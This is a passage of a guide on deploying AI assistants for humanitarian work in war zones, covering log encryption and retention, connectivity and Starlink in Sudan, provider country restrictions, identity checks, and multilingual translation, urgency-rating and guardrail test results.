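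The main decision about the stored log is who holds the key that unlocks it. If the hosting company has the key, a court can order the company to unlock the log. An armed party can threaten local staff if the key is kept in their office. It is safer to use one key that only locks the log, kept on the server in the war zone, and a second that unlocks it, held by staff in another country. Local staff can then truthfully say that they can't open old conversations.

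Encrypting the log so that only colleagues elsewhere can open it slows the work, and if the connection fails, a caseworker can't look up what a patient said last week. If the agency loses the key, it loses the records. A commander may not believe staff who say they can't open the log, or may detain them to pressure the colleagues who can. New messages remain exposed while the server reads them. An intruder who poses as a legitimate user can also get past encryption, as in the Red Cross breach, so the agency should limit how many conversations any one account can open, even with the correct password.

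An agency can **run the model locally** by downloading it onto its own computers, so that no AI company receives the questions or can close the account. A model on a machine in the field can also work when the internet is down. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative argues for having this option, and says humanitarian work needs models that are useful enough and easy to inspect more than it needs the most powerful ones. A modest model can easily give a clinic's opening hours, but it may not be able to answer a complicated legal question.

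The agency has to supply the hardware, electricity and technicians, and it becomes responsible for security, including installing the kind of update the Red Cross missed. Soldiers can also carry away a machine kept in the war zone, along with any text stored on it.

"Local" can also mean the agency's own server in a safer country. Soldiers can't reach it there, but users lose access when their connection fails. A small model on the user's own phone would keep questions off every server, but it would concentrate the risk on a device that a soldier can search at a checkpoint.

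Local hosting helps when the more likely danger comes from a foreign company or the courts of its home country. A distant provider with a sound zero-retention contract may well be safer if a raid on the office is more likely, as long as the office keeps no log of its own.

### Records that people need

Deleting every conversation would leave some users without evidence for a complaint. In the invented district of valley and hill speakers, the agency planned to keep every conversation for a year for this reason, but a complaint usually needs evidence of only one exchange. The agency could instead keep conversations for two weeks, tell users so in the first message, and save an exchange for longer only when someone complains about it. People who complain after that would have no transcript, so staff should still accept complaints without one.

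Fraud checks need even less text. To stop one person from claiming the same aid twice, the agency needs only a stable mark for each claimant. It could turn each phone number into a code, using a formula with a secret key that it should keep away from the list of codes. If the formula had no key, someone with the list could use a computer to try every phone number in the country and see which ones produce the codes. An assistant that only gives information needs no fraud check, so preventing fraud can't justify keeping its log.

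Continuity of care is the strongest reason to keep a record, because a patient with tuberculosis could be harmed if the next health worker can't see which drugs the last one gave. The Red Cross handbook says that agencies should store health data apart from other personal data and limit access to health workers or specifically authorised staff. The assistant should therefore refer the patient to a medical service and delete its own copy, so that the only lasting record is one that people treating the patient can use.

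Some records may matter for decades. *Basic Principles of Data Protection* points out that victims of a conflict or their descendants may need an agency's files to prove their identity or claim reparations, and that few other records may survive. An assistant's log is a poor archive for this because it mixes testimony with thousands of questions about water and buses. If someone wants to leave a statement, a trained person should explain the risk, record the statement separately and store it outside the country.

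The table gives a possible schedule for the invented district. The periods are illustrative, and an agency should adjust them to the local danger.

| Record | What it is for | What to keep, and for how long | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | Handling complaints and correcting errors | Full text for two weeks, then only totals by topic and language | A very small total can still point to one person |
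| Urgent requests | Follow-up by a caseworker | The case notes, until 30 days after the case closes | The most sensitive cases are readable while they are open |
| Complaints | Investigation and appeal | The disputed exchange, until 90 days after the decision | The record shows who criticised the service |
| Claims for aid | Catching double claims | A coded phone number, until the distribution ends | Whoever gets the secret key can recover the numbers |
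| Medical notes | Continuity of care | In the medical service's own system, with a review every three months | An armed party can threaten health workers |
| Staff edits and access to the log | Finding interference | Two years, on a server abroad | The record names staff |

The last row has the longest period because it covers what staff did, not what users asked.

The agency also needs a plan for its records in case its office has to close. The Red Cross handbook requires one for protecting, evacuating or safely destroying records in an emergency. The plan should name who may give the order, and staff should rehearse it using a copy with no real data. Destroying files while soldiers are at the gate could endanger staff, and local law may make it a crime. Automatic deletion every night is much safer, because it leaves staff far less to destroy and lets them show they were following a routine.

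## Deciding who can use the service, and how safely

Deleting records protects the people who use an assistant, but many people in a war zone can't reach one, and for some of them even carrying a phone is dangerous. The fullest evidence on both problems comes from Sudan, where the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023.

### What relief volunteers in Sudan reported

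In November 2026, Ali and colleagues published a study of generative AI in the Emergency Response Rooms, Sudan's volunteer relief network. A researcher who belongs to the network sent a questionnaire to contacts there, who passed it on. Some volunteers with internet access took it in person to colleagues who had none. The researchers received 89 usable responses, 62 of them from people who mainly support Darfur or Kordofan. They then interviewed 15 volunteers in August and September, nine who used generative AI and six who didn't. The interviewees included people in areas controlled by different armed parties.

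| Answer | Share of the 89 respondents |
|---|---|
| Used generative AI in relief work | 55.1% |
| Had a working device whenever they needed one | 55.1% |
| Worried that AI tools could expose sensitive information | 50.6% |
| Worried that someone could monitor what they typed | 49.4% |
| Could charge a device when needed | 47.2% |
| Had internet stable enough for AI tools | 44.9% |
| Said their group could afford the extra costs | 39.3% |

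These figures describe only the people who answered, not all of the network's more than 26,000 members. Most people needed a device, a connection and some safety to take part, so the study probably missed the volunteers with the worst access, and the true share with stable internet may well be lower. Of the 30 non-users, eight didn't know how to use AI and seven distrusted its answers, while five blamed unreliable internet.

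Users most often wanted translation, data analysis or social media posts. Some turned to AI when fighting put experts out of reach. One volunteer was checking solar panels at a dialysis centre without a measuring tape, and he doubted he could return. He gave Gemini photographs and asked whether shadows would fall on the panels, then later discussed its answer with the engineer. Another described a hypothetical girl who has a seizure in a shelter when the journey to a doctor could kill her. Nobody qualified could check the AI's advice in such a case, so the people who need an assistant most may be the least able to catch its mistakes.

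A volunteer who did emergency medical work in Khartoum left his phone at the hospital or hid it to avoid carrying it near the front line. He was thankful that the people who arrested him didn't find it on him. In that period, he said, "having a phone was itself a crime". Fighters could treat messages, search histories or social media posts as signs of support for the enemy, and the owner risked detention or death.

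He needed help that didn't involve a phone, so better encryption would have made no difference. For people who do carry one, an agency can at least avoid sending unrequested messages, since an alert about aid could appear while a soldier is holding the phone. Using a web page instead of an app also leaves no telltale icon on the screen, although the browser may keep the address in its history.

Several volunteers limited what they gave to AI tools. One who runs women's programmes stores beneficiary lists in an online drive but said she would never give an AI tool those lists, account numbers or details of payments to volunteers. Another asks only for a project outline and adds the names and budget by hand. But three others mentioned similar limits and then described steps that seemed to include uploading names, numbers or original records. The researchers couldn't tell whether these three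 had removed identifying details first, and all but one interviewee declined to share their screen. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that volunteers who can repeat a rule also follow it.

Only certain projects and offices had paid versions. Some volunteers shared accounts, and better-connected people did AI work for colleagues. This gives more people access, but it can expose one volunteer's material to another and make it unclear who submitted what.

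A volunteer in North Darfur who didn't use AI feared that people in safer places would "get ahead" and keep advancing for as long as the war lasted. The study didn't measure anyone's skill over time, so this was a prediction. It is plausible partly because AI helps with the paperwork that brings in money. Lacombe Lavigne, in *Can artificial intelligence provide leverage for local organisations?*, cites research in which local organisations had to file 45 to 65 reports a year to secure their funding. A group in a safe town that uses AI to write these faster could win money that a group under fire needs more. Using AI can also damage a group's credibility. One team used AI only to organise a proposal it had written, but the donor told the team it thought AI had written the whole thing.

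### Shutdowns

An armed party can cut off a whole region's access to an assistant by shutting down the network. In Sudan, the army and the RSF have each shut down the internet in areas the other controls, according to the EU asylum agency's *Communication and media presence* (2025). In February 2024, nearly all of the country lost its connection after the RSF reportedly seized internet companies' facilities in retaliation for an army blackout in Darfur. Full service didn't return until May.

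Money is one motive for cutting off service. In *Three years of blackouts in western Sudan*, a telecoms expert told Madibu that taxes take about 40 percent of telecoms revenue, so each side may cut off an area to stop the other from collecting them. An armed party may also cut off people under its own rule. An employee of Zain, a mobile company, said the RSF authorities in West Darfur had ordered its working network shut, and that the company could restore service the same day if the authorities agreed.

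A shutdown also cuts people off from the human help that might replace an assistant. Madibu describes how Adam Osman brought his wife home after she gave birth and then went to work. She became ill and died within hours. Neighbours couldn't call him, and he came home that evening to find that her funeral had begun.

### Satellite terminals and the people who control them

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, has partly restored communication in western Sudan. Typically, someone sets up a terminal in a shop or shelter and charges people by the hour. In Tawila, where many people from the city of El Fasher have fled, one owner paid $120 a month for the service and charged 1,000 Sudanese pounds an hour, according to Sudan Tribune's *Starlink offers fragile digital lifeline for Darfur’s displaced* (2026). Dozens of people queued to pay, but many others couldn't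 afford even half an hour. Smugglers bring the terminals in from Libya or Chad.

Both armed parties have tried to control this route. Global Voices' *Starlink in Sudan* (2024) reports that the army used the state regulator to ban imports of terminals. The RSF reportedly sold access and imposed a kind of tax on it in some areas, while the army offered free Starlink in Omdurman, according to Global Voices' *Internet shutdowns in Sudan allow the bypass of regulations* (2024). Africa Intelligence's *Starlink proves to be double-edged sword for Hemeti* (2026) reports that the RSF also runs military operations over Starlink, so the army has a military reason to target terminals that civilians also depend on.

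El Fasher shows that a change of ruler may do little to help users. While the army still held the city, a terminal owner told Darfur24, a Sudanese news site, that permits cost 40,000 pounds, soldiers got free internet, and intelligence officers watched the premises. An army source confirmed that soldiers had confiscated terminals and said the enemy was using them to gather information. After the RSF captured the city in October 2025, its fighters took terminals and phones from homes, a hospital and people who were fleeing, according to a displaced resident quoted by Darfur24.

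Armed parties can also close this route quickly. Darfur24 reported that the RSF began confiscating terminals in Al-Nuhud, a city in West Kordofan, on 29 November 2025. The following August, the RSF shut down Starlink there again and closed every public market as its reinforcements arrived, according to a local Emergency Response Room cited in Sudan Tribune's *Sudan’s RSF shuts markets and cuts internet in West Kordofan city* (2026). In a gold-mining area of South Darfur, the RSF banned Starlink after an air strike in May 2026. A trader told Darfur24 that people could then send money only through RSF intelligence offices. An agency that moved its assistant to the remaining connection there would have sent its users to those offices.

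Using a shared terminal can itself attract attention. Displaced people in Tawila told a network engineer that they received threats after going online, accusing them of contacting the army. They didn't know how the senders had identified them. A newspaper editor quoted by the EU's asylum agency said the RSF could locate journalists who used Starlink. *The Final Voice Note* (Basher, 2025) describes a journalist in Zalingei who keeps changing satellite cafés so the RSF won't notice him. CPJ, a press freedom group, quotes a local journalist who reported growing harassment and violence against colleagues using these networks.

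None of these accounts establishes how armed parties find people. They may have tracking equipment, but an informer in a crowded shelter could also locate someone. One user told Madibu that there is no privacy at the terminal because people always talk in front of others. With an AI assistant, spoken questions help people who can't read, but everyone waiting nearby can hear them. For those who can read, short text pages that load quickly and stay readable offline cost less and let the user leave sooner.

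In Zalingei, Médecins Sans Frontières asked the local RSF commander to have Starlink networks removed from inside the teaching hospital as part of a request for better protection, according to allAfrica's *MSF Calls for Stronger Security Measures to Protect Its Work* (2026). The report doesn't explain the danger, but a terminal, even one installed by an aid agency, could draw fighters into a hospital or clinic or make it look like a military site.

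The satellite company can also cut off service. In 2024 SpaceX announced that it would stop serving Sudan on 30 April, and 94 humanitarian organisations warned that this would disproportionately harm civilians and aid agencies, according to Internet Society's *Over 90 groups call for Sudan telco infrastructure restoration*. Terminals were still working there in 2026, but an agency can't assume they always will.

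### Country lists and sanctions

Even with a good internet connection, a person may live in a country that an AI company doesn't serve. The table compares OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* with the places where Google offers its Gemini API, which software developers use to build on Gemini. Both lists are from June 2026.

| Place | ChatGPT | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Listed | Listed |
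| Yemen | Listed | Listed |
| Syria | Not listed | Not listed |
| Myanmar | Listed | Not listed |
| Ukraine | Listed "with certain exceptions" | Listed, with no exceptions mentioned |

OpenAI's and Google's lists cover different products, so Myanmar's presence on only OpenAI's list doesn't mean that OpenAI is generally more open. Google also directs developers in unlisted places to Vertex AI, its cloud service. An agency therefore has to check the list for the exact product it plans to use, and check again before launch, because companies change these lists.

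OpenAI doesn't name the parts of Ukraine it excludes, but they are very probably territories under Russian occupation. OpenAI once excluded all of Ukraine because it couldn't block Crimea separately, according to Digital Trends. Google's list doesn't make clear whether people in occupied areas can use the Gemini API. Such a block may be meant to put pressure on Russia, but it also affects Ukrainians who never chose to live under Russian control. The boundary of the blocked area can closely follow the front line, so an assistant that relies on the blocked model would work in one side's territory but not the other's.

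Sanctions can explain why a company leaves a place out, but its list can be stricter than the law. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Syria in 2025, yet Syria was missing from both lists a year later. A Syrian asked for access for learning and daily tasks in a post on Google's developer forum, *Request to enable Google Gemini for everyday users in Syria*. OpenAI's early explanation for leaving countries out was vague. According to Vice, it said that conditions in some places made it difficult or impossible to offer the service in line with its mission. An agency should therefore check separately with a sanctions lawyer and the company.

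An agency that serves people in an unsupported country risks losing its account even if its server is in a supported one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the company may suspend accounts for offering access in an unsupported country as well as for using the service there. Suppose an agency uses one account to run an assistant for Sudan, Yemen and Syria from a server in Geneva. If OpenAI suspended the account over the Syrian users, people in Sudan and Yemen would lose the service too. The agency should get OpenAI's written permission first, or use a separate account and a different model for Syria.

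OpenAI also blocks customers whose payment method is from an unsupported country. A volunteer group whose only bank card is from such a country could therefore lose its account even if its members work in a supported one.

### When an identity rule widens the gap

Suppose an agency's assistant serves two districts of 100,000 people each. In the first, 60 percent of people can get online, and in the second, 20 percent can. The agency then requires a state identity card to use the assistant. Everyone online in the first district has one, but half of those online in the second don't, because an armed movement controls the district and the state's registry office there has closed.

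The reach in each district is:

First district: 100,000 × 0.60 = 60,000

Second district: 100,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 10,000

Before the rule, the assistant could reach three times as many people in the first district as in the second. Now it can reach six times as many, although the agency applies the same rule to everyone. In the Do No Harm framework, this is a distribution effect, because access now follows the division between the state and the movement.

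The gap can also mislead the agency. If 5 percent of people in each district, or 5,000, need a doctor, and the same share of users ask for one, the assistant will receive 3,000 requests from the first district and only 500 from the second. Managers who treat requests as a measure of need would conclude that the first district is six times worse off. They might send six of their seven caseworkers there and only one to the second district, where people already have less help.

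| Arrangement | Reach in first district | Reach in second district |
|---|---|---|
| Identity rule stays | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Rule stays, and the number online in the second district doubles | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Rule goes | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Rule goes, and volunteers reach a quarter of the people who are offline | 70,000 | 40,000 |

Removing the rule helps the second district as much as doubling the number of people online, and it requires no new equipment. The second row is also based on half of the newly connected people having cards, which is optimistic if the registry stays closed. Volunteers then make the largest difference because 80,000 people in the second district are offline, compared with 40,000 in the first.

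### Open or verified access

Agencies have good reasons to want a login. Without one, a single person could fill the queue with false emergencies, claim the same aid several times or run up a large bill with the model provider. A login also lets staff find a user's case if they lose their phone.

Checking identity cards creates a list of users that an armed party could seize, and it lets whoever issues the cards influence who gets help. An authority could refuse cards to a community it distrusts or cancel those of its critics, without contacting the agency. Checking phone numbers instead has the same weakness where people must show identity papers to buy a SIM.

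Identity checks also work poorly against the armed parties, and are more likely to stop a bored teenager or a mother who lost her papers when she fled. An officer posing as a displaced person can show a genuine card, or a false one that his own side has printed.

Even a simple code sent by text message can exclude people. Madibu reports that while Zain's network still worked in West Darfur, people travelled from other states to its capital, El Geneina, to activate or recover their banking and social media accounts, presumably because they needed a mobile signal to receive the codes. Someone with satellite Wi-Fi but no mobile network could open the assistant's login page but couldn't receive the code to log in.

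Volunteers who use commercial chatbots must pass checks that aid agencies don't control. As of November 2025, Anthropic required users of its Claude chatbot to be physically in a supported location and to have a phone number from one (*I don't have a phone number from a supported location*). In 2026 it also began asking some users for identity documents, for instance after suspicious activity, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. Such checks are reasonable in most places because companies have to deal with fraud and misuse. But an automated system might flag several volunteers sharing one account over a satellite link as suspicious, and the account's owner may have no document that is safe to send.

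Open access is the better default for public information, which doesn't run out. Checking users is easier to justify when the service gives out something scarce, such as cash or a caseworker's time. Even then, the agency can often avoid asking for state-issued papers. A caseworker can judge an urgent request by talking to the person, and a clinic can hand out numbered vouchers that each work once.

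Community leaders can also vouch for people who have no papers, but this gives the leaders power over access. Landowners in Somalia's camps used similar power to take a share of families' aid. It is safer to let any of several people vouch, such as a midwife, a teacher or a volunteer, so that no one person can deny someone access.

The agency still has to prevent overload, but the usual method of limiting requests from each internet address fails where people share a connection. In a shelter like the one in Tawila, dozens of people may share one address. If 40 of them each asked one question in an hour, a limit of 20 questions an hour would leave half without an answer. An attacker with several connections could easily get around the limit. The agency could instead slow down repeated identical messages, cap its daily spending and switch to fixed pages of information when it reaches the cap.

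### Help without a connection or a phone

Some people in western Sudan went back to sending letters on paper, which got through when the phones didn't work. A lawyer in Nyala described leaving letters to his family at the bus station, where the transport office sent them on to other towns. An aid activist told Sudan Tribune that people trapped in El Fasher smuggled out handwritten notes. Such letters are slow, and a soldier who searches the bus can read them.

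An agency can plan a safer version before a shutdown. It can print the most common answers and date every sheet, since a price or a clinic's hours may be wrong a week later. A volunteer can carry questions to a place with a connection and bring back the answers, ideally without writing down who asked. The volunteer will still learn something about those people and may be searched on the way. Ali and colleagues warn that handing a task to another responder can shift the risk instead of removing it. They recommend first checking whether the technology puts the responder in extra danger, and involving people who know the current local situation.

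They also recommend low-bandwidth versions and lightweight models for places with unreliable connections. These don't help people who have no phone or are afraid to carry one. Some volunteers don't need AI. In one Emergency Response Room, a specialist already handled the data and reports, so a colleague saw no reason to use it. The researchers therefore want training to be voluntary. A funder that measured success by the number of AI users would push people to take risks for a tool they may not need.

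The offline plan shouldn't depend on places that an armed party would close at the same time as the network. In Al-Nuhud, a notice board in the market would have become useless on the same day as the assistant. Clinics, water points, places of worship and volunteers' homes give people more ways to get information, although a crowd at any of them could attract attention. An agency can rehearse a shutdown by asking staff in each district to get an answer to a routine question without the internet, then recording how long it takes and which districts fail.

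## Choosing and testing languages

A person with a charged phone and a safe connection still gets little from an assistant that doesn't understand their language. *Language and Digital Humanitarian Action* (Kemp, 2024) reports that machine translation covers about 130 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and that it is poor for most of them. Kemp surveyed and interviewed 115 aid workers, technologists and civil society groups for CLEAR Global, a language charity, and the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. The participants volunteered or were known to the two organisations, so their accounts show what can go wrong but not how often.

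### When language follows the front line

Agencies tend to start with the language that reaches the most people, because donors often judge a service by its reach. In Myanmar, some digital services work only in Burmese, although linguistic minorities there face discrimination and sometimes violence. Armed groups from several of those minorities are fighting the state, whose official language is Burmese. An agency that chose Burmese only for its reach would still give one side's speakers better service.

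Agencies also overestimate how well people understand a second language. In Somalia, researchers tested polio vaccine messages in Mahaatiri, the dominant dialect of Somali, on Maay speakers and found that they understood less than agencies had assumed. In Ukraine, one provider at first published only in Ukrainian, and users asked why there was nothing in Russian.

A supplier that lists a language may support only some of its dialects. A technologist told Kemp that language tools handle Saudi and Egyptian Arabic better than Moroccan or Iraqi Arabic, because most of the data comes from Saudi Arabia and Egypt. So an agency whose supplier offers "Arabic" doesn't know how well the assistant will understand someone in Mosul, let alone local slurs and coded terms.

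A service can exclude people who speak a supported language if it doesn't support the **script** they use. During Pakistan's 2022 floods, some Saraiki speakers sent warnings on WhatsApp, which didn't support their script, so they had to improvise spellings in another one. Many people also type their language in Roman letters because it's easier on their keyboard, and a model may process this text less accurately.

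**Place names** cause a similar problem. Ukrainians call one ruined city Bakhmut, while Russian officials call it Artyomovsk. If the assistant's articles contain only one name, a search for the other may find nothing. A translation system may also silently replace the name a user typed with the one more common in its training data. The agency should make every name in local use searchable and check which one appears in the reply, since a user may think it shows which side the agency supports.

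People who don't speak a language the assistant supports often depend on someone who does. In north-east Nigeria, agencies send displaced people text messages about aid in English and Hausa. Speakers of Mafa need others to translate these, and a local informant said thieves exploit this to steal from them. In Uganda, a phone service for reporting sexual exploitation was meant to include refugee women from the Twa minority. Only three people in their community of 200, all young men, shared a language with the organisations involved.

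The agency may not notice any of this, because people who never use a service don't appear in its statistics.

### What a translation score measures

*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) tested four models that anyone can download. Ticona and Anastasopoulos used TICO-19, a collection of sentences about Covid-19 that human translators had put into dozens of languages. They compared the models' translations of about 2,000 sentences with the human ones in each of 30 languages.

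Their main measure, spBLEU, runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many short runs of word pieces in the machine's version also appear in the human version, and penalises output that is too short. Suppose the human version is "Do not drink the water from the well", and the machine writes "Do drink the water from the well". Treating each word as one piece, the machine matches 7 of 7 single words, 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 runs of three and 3 of 4 runs of four. The score is the fourth root of these fractions multiplied together, times a penalty because the output has seven words instead of eight:

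(1 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4)^(1/4) × e^(1 − 8/7) ≈ 0.84 × 0.87 ≈ 0.73

This dangerous mistranslation therefore scores 73. "Never drink well water" is correct but scores zero, because it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the human version. Researchers pool the matches over a whole test set, which evens out such extremes, but a system can still score well overall when one of its translations is missing a "not".

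Ticona and Anastasopoulos treat a translation score below 20 as a sign of substantial information loss and one above 35 as generally understandable, and they would want a score above 50 before using a system for broad public communication. The best score from English was 16.76 into Tigrinya, spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea, and 20.82 into Sorani Kurdish, spoken in Iraq and Iran. Translation into English was much better, at 32.94 from Tigrinya and 36.29 from Sorani Kurdish, so an agency using these models would understand people's messages better than they would understand its instructions.

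Some of the other results are hard to believe. The model that did best in Tigrinya and Sorani scored only 5.63 when translating into Latin American Spanish, but 44.98 into Nigerian Fulfulde, which has far less digital text. Some rows may be mislabelled. But the Tigrinya and Sorani results look sound, because a separate test of commercial systems produced very similar ones.

### Commercial systems in the languages of current wars

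Bansal, Lewis and colleagues ran that test in May and June 2026 for *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026). They put the TICO-19 sentences through Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three of OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Both studies report chrF++, which counts matching runs of letters as well as matching words and is therefore better suited to languages whose words change form. On this measure, paying for a commercial service would have made almost no difference. The best downloadable model scored 26.73 into Tigrinya and the best commercial system 25.41. For Sorani the scores were 42.94 and 43.59.

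Bansal and colleagues call a translation usable if it scores above 45 on chrF++ and above 30 on BLEU, a metric similar to spBLEU, and borderline if it meets only one of these thresholds. The table gives the best chrF++ score from any commercial system for languages spoken in or near current conflicts.

| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 59, usable | 69, usable |
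| Burmese | 55, usable | 62, usable |
| Lingala (Democratic Republic of the Congo) | 66, usable | 52, usable |
| Dari (Afghanistan) | 48, borderline | 66, usable |
| Somali | 47, borderline | 59, usable |
| Sorani Kurdish | 44, unusable | 61, usable |
| Tigrinya (Ethiopian) | 25, unusable | 57, usable |
| Dinka (South Sudan) | 25, unusable | 34, unusable |

Burmese passed in both directions, but the test included none of Myanmar's minority languages. The high score into Lingala came only from Microsoft, whose system scored 19 points above any other. Microsoft may have better data, but its training data may also have included the test sentences, which have been public since 2020.

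Some failures don't show up clearly in an average score. When asked for Kurmanji, another form of Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini answered in Sorani, which uses a different script. The test sentences were about a pandemic, but OpenAI's content filters wrongly blocked 17 to 21 percent of those in Sorani and 27 to 28 percent of those in Lingala, depending on the model, often as hate speech. A filter like this could block requests for help from one community while letting through almost all of those from another.

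Four people also compared samples of the English output with the original English sentences. They judged that between 38 and 60 percent of sentences in Gemini's translations from Dinka had critical errors. One sentence about antiseptic soap became an instruction to kill people. Even in Lingala, which passed the test, about 7 percent of sentences had critical errors.

These results may understate what is possible now. Bansal and colleagues used the smaller models from Google and Anthropic, and switched off GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning to save time and money. Stronger models also now exist. But the sentences are about disease and mostly in careful written language. Hurried messages about checkpoints and shelling would probably be harder. The set also leaves out Ukrainian.

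### Judgements that change with the language

An assistant that sorts requests must judge their urgency as well as translate them. Ticona and Anastasopoulos used ChatGPT to write 100 emergency scenarios, machine-translated them into 29 languages, and asked Meta's Llama 3.2 to rate each one on a six-step scale. The model rated a major gas leak "critical" in English and Indonesian, "medium" in Chinese, "low" in Marathi and "not urgent" in Amharic. It gave valid ratings for at least 80 percent of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages, including English.

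This was the smallest version of an older model, with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and it officially supports neither Marathi nor Amharic. A current large model might not do as badly. Some of the poor results also come from flaws in the translations. In one scenario, people ask for help securing loose objects before a storm, but the Marathi version omits the request. A rater who saw only that version would reasonably judge the scenario less urgent.

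The paper also concludes that people rate urgency consistently across languages, but its evidence for this is weak. Only eight students took part, two for each of four languages, and different students rated the English version and the translation of each scenario. In the published breakdown, no scenario rated "critical" in English kept that rating in translation, whether people or the model rated it. The study shows that ratings can change with language, but it doesn't establish that human staff would be more consistent than the model.

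Larger models were much steadier in an earlier study. Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, asked six models to find human rights violations in 1,000 Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine, and to find attacks on human rights defenders in 1,000 English news reports. They gave the instructions in up to seven languages per set, including Lingala and Burmese, and collected 78,000 labels. They scored each model from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of real cases the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

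Gemini Flash 2.0 averaged 0.80, and its score barely varied with the language of the instructions. Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, averaged 0.56, and its score varied widely. Mistral and another small model, Llama 3 8B, raised false alarms on more than 80 percent of the harmless texts when the instructions were in Lingala or Burmese.

Nemkova and colleagues conclude that a model's training to follow instructions matters more than its size, but their results can't separate training from size because the two unstable models were also very small. They also advise against relying on open models alone, though DeepSeek-V3, one of the steadier models, is open. A more important limitation for an assistant is that the study changed only the language of the instructions. The posts stayed in Russian or Ukrainian and the reports in English, so the results don't show whether any model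 could understand a plea for help written in Lingala.

Consistency can also hide a shared fault. GPT-4.1-mini was steady across languages but missed about 45 percent of the violations.

The guardrail that checks an assistant's answers can have the same problems. Researchers at Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools, tested this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. They wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, then translated them into Farsi to make 60 scenarios. Three language models answered them, and three guardrails scored every answer against a safety policy, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. The policy meant the same thing in both languages, so each guardrail should have given an answer the same score both times.

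| Guardrail | Same answer, clearly different verdict |
|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0 to 3 percent of cases |
| GPT-5-nano | 10 to 21 percent |
| Glider | 36 to 53 percent |

The ranges cover the three models that wrote the answers. "Clearly different" means a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale for FlowJudge and Glider, and a switch between pass and fail for GPT-5-nano.

FlowJudge looks best in the table, but it was also lenient, and a guardrail that approves nearly everything will rarely give conflicting verdicts. It gave one model's Farsi answers an average of about 4.7 out of 5, while a Farsi-speaking researcher, the only person who provided human scores, gave them 3.55. Glider's results come from a single run, so some of its disagreement may be random and would have appeared even if the policy had stayed in English.

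The guardrails also approved answers they couldn't check, since none of them could look up the law. In one scenario, an Iranian in Milan asks how long he has to appeal against a refused asylum claim. The models gave deadlines of around 15 or 30 days, sometimes differing between Farsi and English, and FlowJudge still described an answer as factual.

These studies don't fully establish whether today's strongest models treat both sides of a war equally well when each side uses its own language. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested models specifically for conflict sensitivity, but only in English, which it lists as a limitation. An agency therefore has to run its own tests.

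### A fair draw with an unfair result

Suppose two communities each send 1,000 urgent messages to an assistant, and the agency has 750 places with caseworkers. The system recognises 900 of the first community's messages as urgent but only 600 of the second's. The agency tries to be fair by choosing at random from these 1,500 messages. Each has a one in two chance, so the first community gets about 450 places and the second about 300, although their needs were equal.

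An auditor who checks only the draw will find nothing wrong, because half of the recognised messages from each community got a place. The unfairness happened earlier, when the system missed urgent messages from 100 people in one community and 400 in the other. To find it, someone who knows both languages has to read messages that the system did not mark as urgent.

The table shows how the result changes if the agency or the system does something different.

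| Change | Places for first community | Places for second community |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 450 | 300 |
| The agency doubles the places to 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| The agency reserves 375 places for each community | 375 | 375 |
| Native speakers read the second community's messages and recognise 900 | 375 | 375 |
| The system also marks 600 of the second community's routine messages as urgent | 321 | 429, but only 214 for urgent messages |

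Doubling the places helps both communities but also doubles the gap, from 150 to 300. Reserving them produces equal totals, but the 400 people the system missed still have no chance. Reserving places also requires the agency to sort people by community and defend each side's share, which could start a new dispute. Better recognition produces the same equal totals and gives most of the missed people a chance. If reading a message takes two minutes, one person could read all 1,000 in about 33 hours.

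In the last row, the second community gets more places in total, but half of them go to people with no urgent need. False alarms like those from the small models in Nemkova's study leave fewer places for urgent cases in both communities, so the agency has to measure how many routine messages the system marks as urgent as well as how many urgent ones it misses.

### Mapping, testing and setting a minimum

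The designer should first **map languages against the lines of the conflict**. For each area, the map should show what people speak at home, which script they use, whether they can read it, who controls the territory and how well people understand the main second language. In north-east Nigeria, a map that shows only the most common language would miss the roughly 17 percent of people who speak Hausa poorly or not at all. Women are overrepresented in this group.

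The agency can gather this information from surveys, local groups and people who don't use the service. It can store only totals for each area to avoid creating a list of people by community.

Next, **native speakers should test both the assistant's understanding and its replies**. They should write the test messages themselves, about invented people, with everyday spelling, and with mixed languages and Roman letters if people use them. Recordings for a voice service need particular care, since a voice can identify the speaker. One tester checks whether the assistant understood each message. Another, who hasn't seen the English, reads or listens to the reply and explains what they would do next, to catch errors such as a missing "not".

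Testers should include older people, women and people from each side of the front. They should test the whole service, including the article search, the urgency rating and the guardrail, because a good translation is useless if a filter blocks it. They should count any blank reply as a failure.

Using more test messages gives a more precise result. Bansal and colleagues calculate that 42 sentences leave a margin of error of about 15 percent, and 168 sentences about 7 percent. Finding rare but dangerous errors takes larger tests. If testers find none in 100 replies, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. Even with none in 300, it could be about 1 percent, or ten dangerous replies a day in a service that answers 1,000 messages.

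The agency should then **set a minimum score before anyone sees the results**, or people under pressure to launch will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieved. In the invented district, for example, it could require the assistant to:

- recognise at least 90 percent of urgent messages in both the valley and the hill language
- keep the difference between the two languages within 10 percentage points
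- give no dangerous reply in 300 tests per language.

With 300 urgent messages in each language and both scores near 90 percent, the margin of error on the difference between them is about five points. These limits are illustrative, and a service that only gives clinic hours could set a looser one for clumsy grammar, but not for wrong addresses.

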